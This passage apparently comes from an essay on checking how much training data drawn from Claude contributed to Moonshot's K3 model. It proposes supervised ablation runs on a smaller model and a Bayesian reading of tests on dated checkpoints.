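Only Moonshot can supply good evidence of how much the Claude data contributed to K3. It could repeat K3's post-training on a much smaller model, once with the Claude data and once without, at a small fraction of the cost of two full runs. The result might not carry over exactly to K3, but it would be far better evidence than anything now public. Moonshot would have to let an examiner choose the data and watch the runs, because a lab with something to hide could leave out the most useful examples.

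Dated checkpoints would be simpler to examine. Following Heuer's last step, the two sides should agree beforehand on the tests and on how to interpret the results. Suppose they agree that finding a checkpoint from before June 9 that scores nearly as well as the released K3 would be 20 times as likely if Fable contributed little as if it contributed a lot. If the examiner had put the probability that Fable contributed a lot at 80%, finding such a checkpoint would lower it to 17%. This would not clear Moonshot of using older Claude models. To test that, the examiner would need a checkpoint from before the lab first trained on Claude's answers.
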